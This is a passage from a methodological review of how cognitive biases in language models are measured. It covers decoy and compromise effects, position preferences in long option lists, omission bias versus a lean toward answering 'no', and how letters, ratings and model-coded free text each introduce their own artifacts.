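The results for individual orders were much less stable. For the nursing job, GPT-4 almost always chose the target when the list ran decoy, competitor, target, and almost never chose it when the decoy was removed. A study that used only that order would have reported a decoy effect of nearly 100 percentage points. GPT-4's choice probabilities were often this close to zero or one, so its 600 replies per job carry little more information than six would, and the significance tests again overstate the evidence.

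The second experiment is more convincing. Valkanova and Yordanov gave the third candidate every combination of qualifications, which covers both the reversed decoy and the neutral control. A candidate worse only than the target raised the target's share, a candidate worse only than the competitor lowered it, and one worse than both had little influence. No slot preference can produce that pattern, because the third candidate appeared in the same set of slots with each combination. The effect that had been missing for mechanical engineers also appeared when the decoy had the same degree as the target, although choosing a favorable combination after seeing all the results is weak evidence on its own.

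The decoy affected GPT-3.5's choices only when the prompt gave it the same gender as the target, using "his" or "her". A long warning about decoy effects, with a worked example and advice on avoiding them, had no consistent effect. It reduced or reversed GPT-4's bias for some jobs and slightly increased it for others.

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so they show that decoy effects can occur in language models but not whether current models have them. A model without the effect would still resemble people in some settings. In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021) let each subject choose one money lottery and then played it out. Of the 74 subjects who saw two lotteries, 66% chose the target, compared with 54% of the 78 who also saw a decoy. The drop was not statistically significant, and the results show no sign of a decoy effect.

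### What any third option does

A decoy is one of several kinds of third option that can change the odds between two others. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested GPT models for four such effects: attraction (another name for the decoy effect), compromise, similarity and repulsion. In the similarity effect, a new option takes choices mainly from the option it resembles. In the repulsion effect, an inferior option makes its superior neighbor less popular.

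Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested for similarity and attraction effects in Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. They registered their predictions in advance and made 299,463 calls to the system, which classified texts such as bank customers' questions. For each text, they took the correct label and the strongest wrong one, added a third label, and presented the three in all six orders. They then measured how the third label changed the log-odds between the original two. The third label resembled the correct one, resembled the wrong one, paraphrased the wrong one, or was unrelated to both.

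A label resembling the wrong answer took probability from it, which moved the log-odds 0.10 toward the correct answer when the label was listed last. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of an attraction effect. A paraphrase of the wrong answer moved the log-odds by 0.36. Near an even split, these shifts equal about 2 and 9 percentage points.

The position of the added label changed the results considerably. The table gives the shift toward the correct answer.

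| Added label | Listed last | Listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the correct answer | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Resembles the wrong answer | +0.10 | +0.18 |

Someone who added labels only at the top, and only ones resembling the correct answer, would have found an attraction effect of 0.10. Half the difference between the rows gives a similarity effect of about 0.04 to 0.05 in both columns. Most of the apparent change with position was therefore the same for both kinds of label, and making the added option resemble each answer in turn removes it.

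These labels were not strictly decoys, because a decoy is a worse version of another option and these wrong labels only resembled each other. The result counts against the general idea that an option is chosen more often when a similar one is present, but it doesn't show how Jev would respond to an inferior product.

Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, though the direction varied between texts. Repeated calls with identical options also gave slightly different answers, so the average size of the shift, ignoring direction, would be above zero even if the label had no effect. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every menu twice and subtracted the variation between repeats from the shift they reported. Anyone who reports the size of a shift without its direction needs the same correction.

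Buchanan and Foster (2026) used only the neutral control in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked 12 models to choose between two investments described by expected return and risk, then added a third that was worse than both. They presented each menu again with the first two options swapped, and averaged the log-odds across the two orders to remove any position preference.

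The independence score is 1 if adding the third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, and falls toward 0 the more those odds change. It ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. If every menu had shifted equally, these scores would correspond to log-odds changes of about 0.2 and 2.7. The larger change would turn a 50/50 split into 94/6. The score ignores direction, so it cannot show which option gained.

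Buchanan and Foster found that models with severe position preferences tended to have low independence scores, and suggested that the same sensitivity to position causes both. A constant preference for one position can't directly cause the low scores, because their correction removes it from each menu separately. Two models also don't fit the pattern. Gemma 2 chose almost evenly between identical investments but scored 0.33 on independence, while Ministral 3 strongly favored one of two identical investments but scored 0.82.

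A simpler explanation is that some models produce larger log-odds for everything. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model's log-odds respond to an investment's value. Among the seven open models, this estimate predicts the ranking of independence scores better than position preference does. Llama 3.1 8B responds about one-fortieth as strongly as Gemma 4 and scores as the most consistent. A high score may therefore mean only that a model has weak preferences.

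These two studies mean that a two-option menu is a poor baseline for a decoy test. If an irrelevant third option already shifts the odds, the decoy's effect is only the additional shift it causes.

### Compromise effects and the middle slot

The compromise effect is the human tendency to choose the option with middling attributes. For example, people are more likely to choose a mid-priced camera over a cheap one when a very expensive, very good camera is also available.

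Sorting the products by price puts the mid-priced camera in the middle of the list, so a preference for the middle position looks like a compromise effect. Suppose a model ignores content and, given three options, is twice as likely to pick the middle one as either of the others. With only the cheap and mid-priced cameras on offer, it picks each half the time. With all three, it picks the mid-priced camera 50% of the time and each of the others 25%. Counting only choices of the cheap or mid-priced camera, the mid-priced camera's share has risen from 50% to 67%, which appears as a compromise effect of 17 points.

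Aiming the third option at each product in turn protects a decoy test well, but it doesn't work here. If the researcher adds a very cheap camera at the other end of the price range, the previously cheapest camera moves to the middle of the sorted list and gains in the same way. To break the link between price and position, the researcher has to run all six orders, only two of which put the mid-priced camera in the middle slot. The content-blind model then picks each camera a third of the time.

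Valkanova and Yordanov presented their three candidates in all six orders, so option order doesn't confound their evidence of a compromise effect. When the third candidate had one year of the first skill and eight of the second, the target became the most balanced of the three, and GPT-4 chose it more often. When the third candidate was itself the most balanced, the target's share fell markedly. GPT-3.5 showed much weaker signs of both shifts.

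A compromise option can also be a course of action rather than a mid-range product. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) turned moral dilemmas into four-option choices, with the two original responses as A and B, a compromise as C and a reframed solution as D. Most models chose the compromise most often, and some commercial models chose it in around half of their decisions. People also chose it most often, so a real preference is plausible. But a bias toward the third position or the letter C would also make the compromise more common, and swapping it with option A would show how much of the result depends on its placement.

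### Longer menus

Shopping sites and search tools show far more than three options, and position matters more as the list grows. *Overwhelmed by Choice* gave models between 5 and 160 candidates, exactly one of them correct, in tasks such as medical diagnosis and finding relevant passages. With 160 candidate diagnoses, the share of answers that fell in the first fifth of the list was

- 81% for Llama-3.1-8B
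- 69% for Phi-4-mini
- 46% for Qwen3-30B

The correct diagnoses were spread evenly, so a model that found them all would have put 20% of its answers at the front of the list. Reversing the numbering showed that the excess of answers there came from a preference for position, not for low numbers.

Accuracy fell at the same time. Phi-4-mini went from 85% with five diagnoses to 9% with 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much better but still dropped from 98.5% to 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640. Part of the drift may reflect the models' growing uncertainty. Extra length alone does not seem to be the main cause. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of the three models listed above by at most 8.5 points, although the longest menus were more than twice that long.

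Rajput and colleagues also found that Jev's odds became less stable as they added more options. They always listed the two main labels first and added unrelated ones below. The typical shift in log-odds grew from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255. Scoring each option with a separate yes-or-no question almost eliminated the shifts but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points.

These tasks show that a decoy test on a realistic product page has to control for position, though they do not measure decoy effects themselves because they have correct answers. A target in tenth place and a competitor in hundredth do not have an equal chance of being chosen even without a decoy, and a decoy near the bottom may have no influence because the model rarely chooses anything there. Running every order of 160 products is impossible, but researchers can pick three slots, near the top, middle and bottom,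 and put the target, competitor and decoy through all six arrangements while shuffling the remaining products for each call. Repeating this with the decoy aimed at the competitor keeps the main comparison between lists of the same length.

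## Omission bias and the preference for answering "no"

Tests of omission bias often use a yes-or-no question about taking an action, such as "Will you cancel the transfer?" "Yes" means acting and "no" means not acting, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question will seem to prefer inaction. A model that favors whichever answer comes last will also seem to prefer inaction, because the usual instruction, "Answer yes or no", puts "no" last.

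### Three preferences behind one "no"

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) describes a driver who has hit and badly injured a deer. A friend in the car knows how to euthanize it. In one version the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. The first and third questions in the table come from the paper. The second and fourth, added here, swap what "yes" and "no" mean. The last three columns show how a model would answer if it had only one strong preference.

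| Situation | Question | "Yes" means | Prefers not to act | Prefers the word "no" | Prefers euthanasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend waits | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | Acting | No | No | Yes |
| Friend waits | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Not acting | Yes | No | No |
| Friend is about to start | Will you stop your friend? | Acting | No | No | No |
| Friend is about to start | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Not acting | Yes | No | Yes |

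The first and third questions together rule out a preference for euthanasia, which would produce one "yes" and one "no". They cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Let *h* be the appeal of euthanasia, *k* the pull toward not acting and *w* the pull toward the word "yes", which is negative if the model favors "no". Then the log-odds of answering "yes" to the four questions, in order, are

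- *h* − *k* + *w*
- −*h* + *k* + *w*
- −*h* − *k* + *w*
- *h* + *k* + *w*

The first and third questions average to *w* − *k*, so they measure only the difference between the two pulls. On these two questions, a pull of 1 toward inaction produces the same answers as a pull of 1 toward "no". The average of all four questions is *w*. Subtracting the average for the questions where "yes" means acting from the average for those where it means not acting, then halving the result, gives *k*.

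The pull *w* still mixes the effect of the word itself with the effect of its position in the instruction. Asking each question once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes" separates the two effects, which makes eight prompts per scenario. The reworded questions should avoid "not", because answering "no" to "Will you not stop your friend?" could mean either that you will stop your friend or that you won't.

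### A lean toward "no" in four models

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found both an omission bias and a preference for "no". According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the study tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

Their first study compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the greater good. The models were more altruistic than people on these. The other 13 set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, for example in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models usually endorsed inaction on these, and more so than people did. Dolan reports that this held whether or not the action broke a moral rule.

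The second study, with 474 people, reworded the questions. According to Huang (2026), *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which reused these materials, some dilemmas have an action version and an omission version, and some closing questions have a reworded version in which "yes" selects the other course. These are the two variations needed to tell *k* from *w*. In the second study, the models still favored inaction, and most also leaned toward "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not lean toward "no". In an earlier preprint of the study, neither did GPT-4o.

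A third study, with 491 people, repeated the comparison on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. According to the news site 404 Media, the yes-no bias in this study averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

According to 404 Media, these questions asked whether someone was wrong to do something, and then whether they were wrong not to do it. A respondent can sincerely answer "no" to both, because sometimes neither choice is wrong. Part of the models' larger gap could therefore come from judging people more leniently rather than from preferring the word "no". The second study's reworded dilemmas are better evidence of that preference if both versions of the question ask for a choice between the same two actions.

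The last study looked for the source of the biases in three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chatbot use probably causes both. The comparison covers only one model family, and a pretrained model's lack of bias is weak evidence if its answers barely depend on the dilemma. Centaur is more informative because it shows that not all fine-tuning has this effect.

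### OMIT and its 218 pairs

Lee and colleagues wanted a larger test than 13 dilemmas. They started with 680 ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection, MoralChoice, and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs like the two deer stories. They then had GPT-4.1 mini answer each pair as each of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian and a Kantian. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least one philosopher consistently favored one outcome and at least one other consistently favored the opposite.

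They then gave 13 models the pairs without assigning them a role. They scored "no" to both questions as omission bias, "yes" to both as action bias, and one of each as a consistent preference for an outcome. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
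| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model that chose by coin toss would answer "no" twice on 25% of pairs and "yes" twice on another 25%. The top five models answer "no" twice far more often than "yes" twice, so their inconsistent answers are not just noise.

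"No" means inaction in all 436 prompts, and every prompt ends with "Answer yes or no". The benchmark therefore measures *w* − *k* combined with any effect of the order of the two words. Gemma's 55% could come from a preference for inaction, for the word "no", for the last-printed answer, or from any combination. Gemini's 22.7% could equally come from a preference for acting or for the word "yes".

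Lee and colleagues conclude that omission bias is "not merely a surface-level artifact of prompt wording". Their main argument is that models show more of it in contested scenarios. The eight models in their main evaluation answered "no" twice on an average of 30% of the 218 selected pairs and 12% of a random sample of the rejected ones. Every model had a higher rate on the selected pairs. The rate also rose with the number of different answer patterns among the five philosophers. Scenario length and the amount of harm described could not explain the increase.

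A preference for the word "no" would produce the same result. Suppose a model favors "no" by a constant 1 in log-odds and has no preference for inaction. If it also favors one outcome over the other by 3 in log-odds, it answers "no" to both questions 12% of the time. If it is undecided between the outcomes, it does so 53% of the time. Selecting contested scenarios would therefore raise the rate of double "no" answers even in a model with no omission bias.

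The number of answer patterns is also a flawed predictor because it partly counts the kind of answer it is supposed to predict. Only four patterns are possible: yes-no, no-yes, yes-yes and no-no. Lee and colleagues defined strong disagreement as three different patterns, so every such scenario includes a philosopher who said "no" twice or "yes" twice. In addition, one model played all the philosophers, and it may itself lean toward "no".

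### What changing the prompt did to the scores

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts meant to reduce the bias. The figures are averages over the eight models.

| Prompt | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
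| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

They suggest that a model commits to inaction too early when it has to answer first, and that its later reasoning justifies that answer. The results would also fit an early commitment to the word "no". When the models thought step by step, they answered "no" to both questions in a pair as often as they answered "yes" to both, so the lean toward "no" disappeared on average. They still contradicted themselves on 28% of pairs.

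The prompts differed in reply format as well as instructions. Those that asked for a principle or a reversed default ended with "Answer 1: yes|no", while the other three used separate "ANSWER: yes" and "ANSWER: no" lines. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" twice on 96% and 90% of pairs under the first format, compared with 38% to 49% under the second. Other models did not split this way, but for Llama the reply format may have mattered more than the reasoning. Running the direct prompt with both endings would test this.

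Rewording the questions so that "yes" means inaction would settle whether Gemma is biased toward inaction or toward the word "no". "Will you cancel the scheduled transfer?" would become "Will you let the scheduled transfer go through?", and "Will you initiate the repayment?" would become "Will you keep the money?" If the bias is toward inaction, Gemma should answer "yes" to both reworded questions about as often as it answered "no" to both originals. If the bias is toward the word, it should still answer "no". Two questions for each of the 436 stories would take 872 calls, or 1,744 with both orders of "yes" and "no".

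### Separating the word from its position

Huang made this separation on a larger scale, with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study made 1.35 million calls across 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the models were asked to do. The 20 dilemmas came from Cheung and colleagues, 19 of them word for word. Several models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

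One of the design's three parts measures a model's stance on each dilemma without asking for a yes or no. The model rates how morally acceptable one of the two courses of action is, on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The question has 24 versions, which vary the scale, its direction, the wording and the course being rated. The average gives a stance score between −1 and 1, with positive values favoring the cost-benefit course. The ratings also depend on the form of the question, but only slightly, typically varying by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions.

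The next part uses two prompts that are identical except that one has "Do you APPROVE" of the cost-benefit course and the other has "Do you OPPOSE" it. A coherent model that answers "yes" to one in 30% of replies should answer "yes" to the other in 70%. The flip score is the sum of the two "yes" rates minus 1, which gives 0 for a coherent model, −1 for one that always answers "no" and 1 for one that always answers "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91.

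Huang repeated both questions with the answer words in the opposite order, which splits the score into two components. The second row of the table is calculated from the values Huang reports for these components.

| Instruction | Flip score | "Yes" as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| "yes or no" | −0.91 | 5% |
| "no or yes" | −0.48 | 26% |

The average of the two scores, −0.70, measures the preference for the word "no" in either position. Half the difference between them, −0.21, measures the effect of position. Sonnet 4.5 favors the last-printed answer, which is "no" in the usual order, so both preferences favor "no" there. A researcher who used only that order would attribute the whole −0.91 to the word.

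The Sonnet 4.5 figures are weak because the split needs usable replies to all four prompts in a set, and only 43% of the sets had them. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a safer example because 91% of its sets were complete. It scored −0.74, of which −0.40 came from the word and −0.33 from position.

Answering "no" to both questions can be coherent, since a neutral person may neither approve nor oppose. Huang gives three reasons to doubt that neutrality explains the scores. When models could answer in their own words, they nearly always chose a course of action. The preference for "no" fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", even though the approve and oppose questions stayed the same. And two models that were both close to undecided on nearly every dilemma had very different word components, −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.01 for GPT-5.4 mini.

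### A preference for the affirmative verdict

In a yes-or-no question, "yes" is both a word and a verdict that agrees with the question. Changing the printed order does not separate these. So Huang's third part replaces the words with neutral labels, as in "Answer ONLY with a single letter: 'A' for yes or 'B' for no." It then crosses three things:

- approve or oppose
- which letter stands for yes
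- which letter comes first

This makes eight prompts per dilemma. A model prefers the affirmative verdict if it tends to agree with the question whichever letter stands for agreement. A score of 0 means no such preference, and 1 means the model always agrees. The table shows the eight models that ran without reasoning.

| Model | Flip score | Word part | Position part | Affirmative verdict, letters |
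|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

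The four models at the top leaned toward the word "no" but hardly toward either verdict. When the answers were labeled with letters, Sonnet 4.5 instead leaned toward one of the letters by 0.40, although that figure is based on only 11 dilemmas.

GPT-5.6 Luna shows the opposite pattern. It looks almost unbiased on the flip test, but with letters it gave the affirmative verdict in 71% of replies. Huang's estimates imply that it said it approved of the cost-benefit course 57% of the time and said it opposed the same course 85% of the time. These rates add up to 142%, but they would add up to 100% if the answers were coherent. Swapping the letters or their order can't remove this preference for the affirmative, because it doesn't depend on either. The score was almost as high with numerals (0.38) and with plus and minus signs (0.39).

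Huang interprets the near-zero flip score as hiding Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict, but Huang's own data give this little support. Something in the yes-or-no version would have to cancel the preference, and the obvious candidate is a pull toward the word "no". In one test, the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, and each word stood for each verdict equally often. Luna leaned toward one of the words by only 0.02, while its preference for the affirmative verdict was still 0.36. The preference may therefore arise only when a prompt supplies a code such as "A for yes", and may not affect ordinary yes-or-no questions.

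The result also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang repeated the test on three models, fully rewording the questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.13, and the interval for the new estimate includes zero. Its word part went from −0.03, which is almost no lean, to −0.29, a lean toward "no". The 0.42 therefore describes Luna's answers to approve-oppose questions with coded labels.

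The reworded questions strengthened the lean toward "no" in the other two models. Haiku's flip score went from −0.74 to −0.94. Sonnet 4.5's went from −0.91 to −0.96, which means about 98% of its replies were "no".

OMIT also tested Sonnet 4.5, which said "no" in only 59% of replies. The two studies used different dilemmas and reply formats, and OMIT's prompts often spell out what follows from each answer, which may give a model more information than the answer word alone. Huang's results are a good reason to suspect that a preference for the word "no" affects OMIT's scores, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

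### Telling robustness from saturation

A flip score near zero can mean that the form of the question hardly affects a model, or that the model favors one answer to these particular dilemmas so strongly that the form has little room to change it. Huang fits two parameters for each type of pull to distinguish these cases.

Let θ be the model's stance on a dilemma, taken from the ratings. The log-odds of choosing the cost-benefit course are

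- (θ + *m*)/*s* when "yes" selects it
- (θ − *m*)/*s* when "no" selects it

The parameter *m* is the pull toward "yes", in the same units as the stance, and *s* is how far the stance has to move to change the answers, so a small *s* means a decisive model. The fit uses the differences between dilemmas. If a pull exists, the two versions of a question should get different answers in dilemmas where θ is near zero and the same answers where θ is far from zero.

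Two invented models show why both parameters matter. The gap is the percentage-point difference in choices of the cost-benefit course between the two versions.

| Model | *m* | *s* | Gap at θ = 0.5 | Gap at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | −0.02 | 0.40 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| Saturated | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.2 | −96 |

On a test of dilemmas like the one at θ = 0.5, the saturated model looks better than the robust one. But when a dilemma is evenly balanced, the saturated model's choice depends almost entirely on which option is worded as "yes" and which as "no".

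Three of Huang's configurations had small word effects for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a pull would have been easy to detect, but the estimate of *m* was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on just three. The fit gives it a pull of 1.2 in log-odds toward "no" and 0.4 toward the first-printed answer, which partly cancel in the usual order. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive, with an *s* of 0.03, that the data are insufficient to determine whether it has a pull.

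Even the result for GPT-5.4 mini does not prove robustness. The interval for *m* runs from −0.12 to 0.09, so the answer word could still have an effect large enough to matter. The result also covers only the answer word, and the same model favored the affirmative verdict by 0.22 when it replied with letters.

Huang tested the fit by predicting Haiku's results on ten new dilemmas before decoding its yes-or-no answers. The predicted word part was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position part was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The fit is therefore more useful for diagnosing a low score than for correcting individual answers.

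### How far Huang's estimates can be trusted

The 1.35 million calls cover only 18 dilemmas, so the effective sample is 18, and more replies to the same stories would not make the estimates apply more widely. Huang also did not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. Of the 276 effects in the main results, 139 have intervals that exclude zero, while chance alone would produce about 14. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one effect above 0.05. In a simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average, and only 63% in the worst case. The effects for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku are far too large for these problems to explain, but a component of 0.03 or 0.05 is weak evidence.

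A model's preferences can also change while its name stays the same. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to matching prompts in June and August 2026. An order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while the approve-oppose contrast stayed at −0.27. A researcher who collects one half of a comparison in June and the other in August could mistake this change for an effect of the wording.

### Omission bias in ratings

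Huang's ratings also allow a check for omission bias without yes-or-no answers. Five of the dilemmas have an action version and an omission version. These labels imply that the cost-benefit course requires an action in the action version and only inaction in the omission version. If so, a preference for inaction should raise the stance score in the omission version. The table gives the omission score minus the action score for the eight models without reasoning. The names are Huang's short labels.

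| Dilemma | Average difference | Range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 0.63 | 0.26 to 1.00 |
| Assisted suicide | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.35 |
| RAF | 0.08 | −0.19 to 0.23 |
| Medicine | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| Ransom | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.04 |

All eight models shifted toward omission bias on the first two dilemmas but showed no consistent direction on the other three. The average over all five is 0.18, but most of it comes from the endowment story. Five pairs are too few to estimate a general tendency, and the versions may differ in more than who has to act. A preference for one answer word cannot explain the first two rows, though, because the models gave these ratings as numbers.

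## Choosing an answer format: letters, free text and reasoning

Asking for ratings instead of "yes" or "no" removes one artifact, but every answer format brings others with it.

| Format | What it removes | What it adds | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or other label | Doubt about which option the model chose | Label and position preferences | Cross labels with order |
| Yes or no | Option labels | Preferences for a word, for its place in the instruction, and for agreeing | Reverse the question and the order of the words |
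| Rating | The choice between two printed options | Effects of the scale's wording, direction and symbols | Reverse the scale and rate both courses |
| Full text of an option | The need to reply with a label | Errors in matching replies to options | Score some items with obvious answers |
| Free text coded by a second model | Printed answer options | The coder's own errors and preferences | Swap the coder's categories and code a sample by hand |
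| Any of these after reasoning | Some artifacts, in some models | Cost, unfinished replies and an uncertain amount of reasoning | Run the same model with and without reasoning, and record how much it reasoned |

Letters are the easiest format to score, and a crossed design can measure their artifacts. In the NonsenseQA experiments, writing out the option in full helped more than removing the letters, but it leaves the position preference in place.

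Asking a model for ratings instead of a choice changes the task as well as the answer format. A model that rates two programs in separate conversations never has to choose between them, so its ratings cannot directly confirm or refute a bias defined by choices.

Ratings also have artifacts. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave two personality questionnaires with five-point scales to 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, each answering as five different personas. It used five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols (1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5). On average, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by half a point to a full point. In most models, changing the instructions or the symbols moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the item. For many items,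 these four changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did. The models were small and the personas may have said little about the traits being measured, so the persona could matter more with larger models or more relevant descriptions.

The larger models Huang tested gave steadier ratings. Whether the question asked if an action was "acceptable", if it was "right" or what one "should" do accounted for 45% of the variation between versions. The direction of the scale accounted for another 20%, and using a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 for only 2% to 3%. A tester who can run only a few versions should therefore vary the wording and direction before the length of the scale.

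### Order effects that reverse with the format

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* shows why a preference measured in one format cannot be used to correct answers in another. The models judged whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong or acceptable. They then had to answer again, in some conditions after a user had objected. The second answer took one of three forms:

- open restatement, a free reply that ended with a fixed line naming the verdict
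- yes or no
- a letter standing for one of the two verdicts

Each form listed the possible answers in both orders. Most models showed little order effect, but GPT-5-mini showed a large one that changed direction with the form. It leaned toward the first-listed answer by 15.8 points in open restatement, and toward the last by 23.3 points with yes or no and by 12.9 points with letters. Subtracting the lean measured in open restatement from the yes-or-no answers would have increased the error from 23 points to 39.

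Open restatement produced an order effect because the instruction for the final line still named "wrong" and "acceptable", and one of them had to come first.

Huang's data contain a similar reversal. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward the last-printed answer by 0.13 when the answers were "yes" and "no", on a scale where 1 means that position always determines the choice. It leaned toward the first-printed answer by 0.13 when plus and minus signs stood for "yes" and "no". When A and B stood for them, it hardly leaned either way.

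The answer format also changed the size of the effect that the sycophancy study was meant to measure. In open restatement, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 21.7 percentage points more often with the objection "I don't think your answer is right" than without it. With yes-or-no answers, the difference was 4.2 points.

The preference for "no" can grow during the experiment. Before any objection, no model's lean toward "yes" or "no" on the moral stories exceeded 6.6 points. When a user stated a contrary opinion with certainty, Sonnet 4.6's answers shifted toward "no" by 26.4 points. A researcher who measured the answer-word preference only in the control condition would have missed this shift. The same could happen in a framing test if the wording about deaths makes a model more likely to say "no", so each wording needs its own reversed questions.

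### When the first letter and the written answer disagree

A researcher can read the probability of each option letter at the point where the answer should begin, instead of collecting replies. This takes little compute and avoids the sampling problem that saturation causes. Schwager and colleagues obtained their ratings this way. The method is accurate only if the model would begin its reply with a letter.

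Suppose a model gives 3% probability to "A" as its first token and 1% to "B". The other 96% goes to words such as "I", which begin a sentence. If 80% of those sentences end up choosing B, then

- the letters alone suggest that the model chooses A 75% of the time (0.03/0.04)
- its written replies choose A 22% of the time (0.03 + 0.96 × 0.2)

The two readings lead to opposite conclusions even though neither contains an arithmetic error. The letter A poses another problem because it can begin an ordinary sentence, as in "A difficult choice".

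Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that the probabilities of a model's first token disagree with the answers it writes, and in work by Röttger and colleagues, forced choices differed from unconstrained answers. Schwager and colleagues cite both and added formatting instructions to their prompts for this reason, but still list the mismatch as a limitation.

Testers can check for it by reporting the total probability of the option letters, which was only 4% in the example. If the total is well below 100%, or differs between conditions, they should collect written replies. Even when neither is true, a sample of written replies from every condition is useful.

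When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer letter in a single run is less useful. Once the model has written "so the gamble is better", the next letter is almost certain, even though another run might have reached the opposite conclusion. Estimating how often the model chooses each option therefore requires many complete replies.

### Free text and a model that codes it

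Huang also tested a format with no printed answers, in which the models read a dilemma and stated a decision in their own words. One of the 12 prompts asked "What would you do?" and told the model not to answer with yes, no or a letter. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then coded each reply as choosing the cost-benefit course, following a moral rule, or making no clear commitment.

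The 21 configurations in this experiment produced 23,035 replies. For 97.5% of them, both coders recorded a commitment to the same course. The coders agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply committed to a course at all.

Each coder is a language model choosing from a short list of categories, so it may favor the first category or a particular category name. Two coders with the same preference can agree on a wrong answer, which means high agreement does not rule out these artifacts. Huang therefore swapped the order of the categories and, in a separate test, replaced their names with neutral labels and switched which label stood for which category.

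| Change to the coder's prompt | Anthropic coder | OpenAI coder |
|---|---|---|
| Order of categories swapped | 2 of 2,269 codes changed | 9 of 2,304 codes changed |
| Neutral labels | 2 of 1,130 codes changed | 3 of 1,152 codes changed |

None of these changes turned one course into the other. Coding a clear decision is much easier than making one, which probably explains why the coders were so stable.

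The coders were less reliable at judging whether a reply committed to a course of action. Huang coded 120 deliberately difficult replies by hand without seeing the models' codes. The hand codes matched the Anthropic coder on 88% and the OpenAI coder on 78%, and only one mismatch involved opposite courses. If one condition in a test draws more hedged replies, the result could therefore depend on how firmly a reply must commit before the coder counts it.

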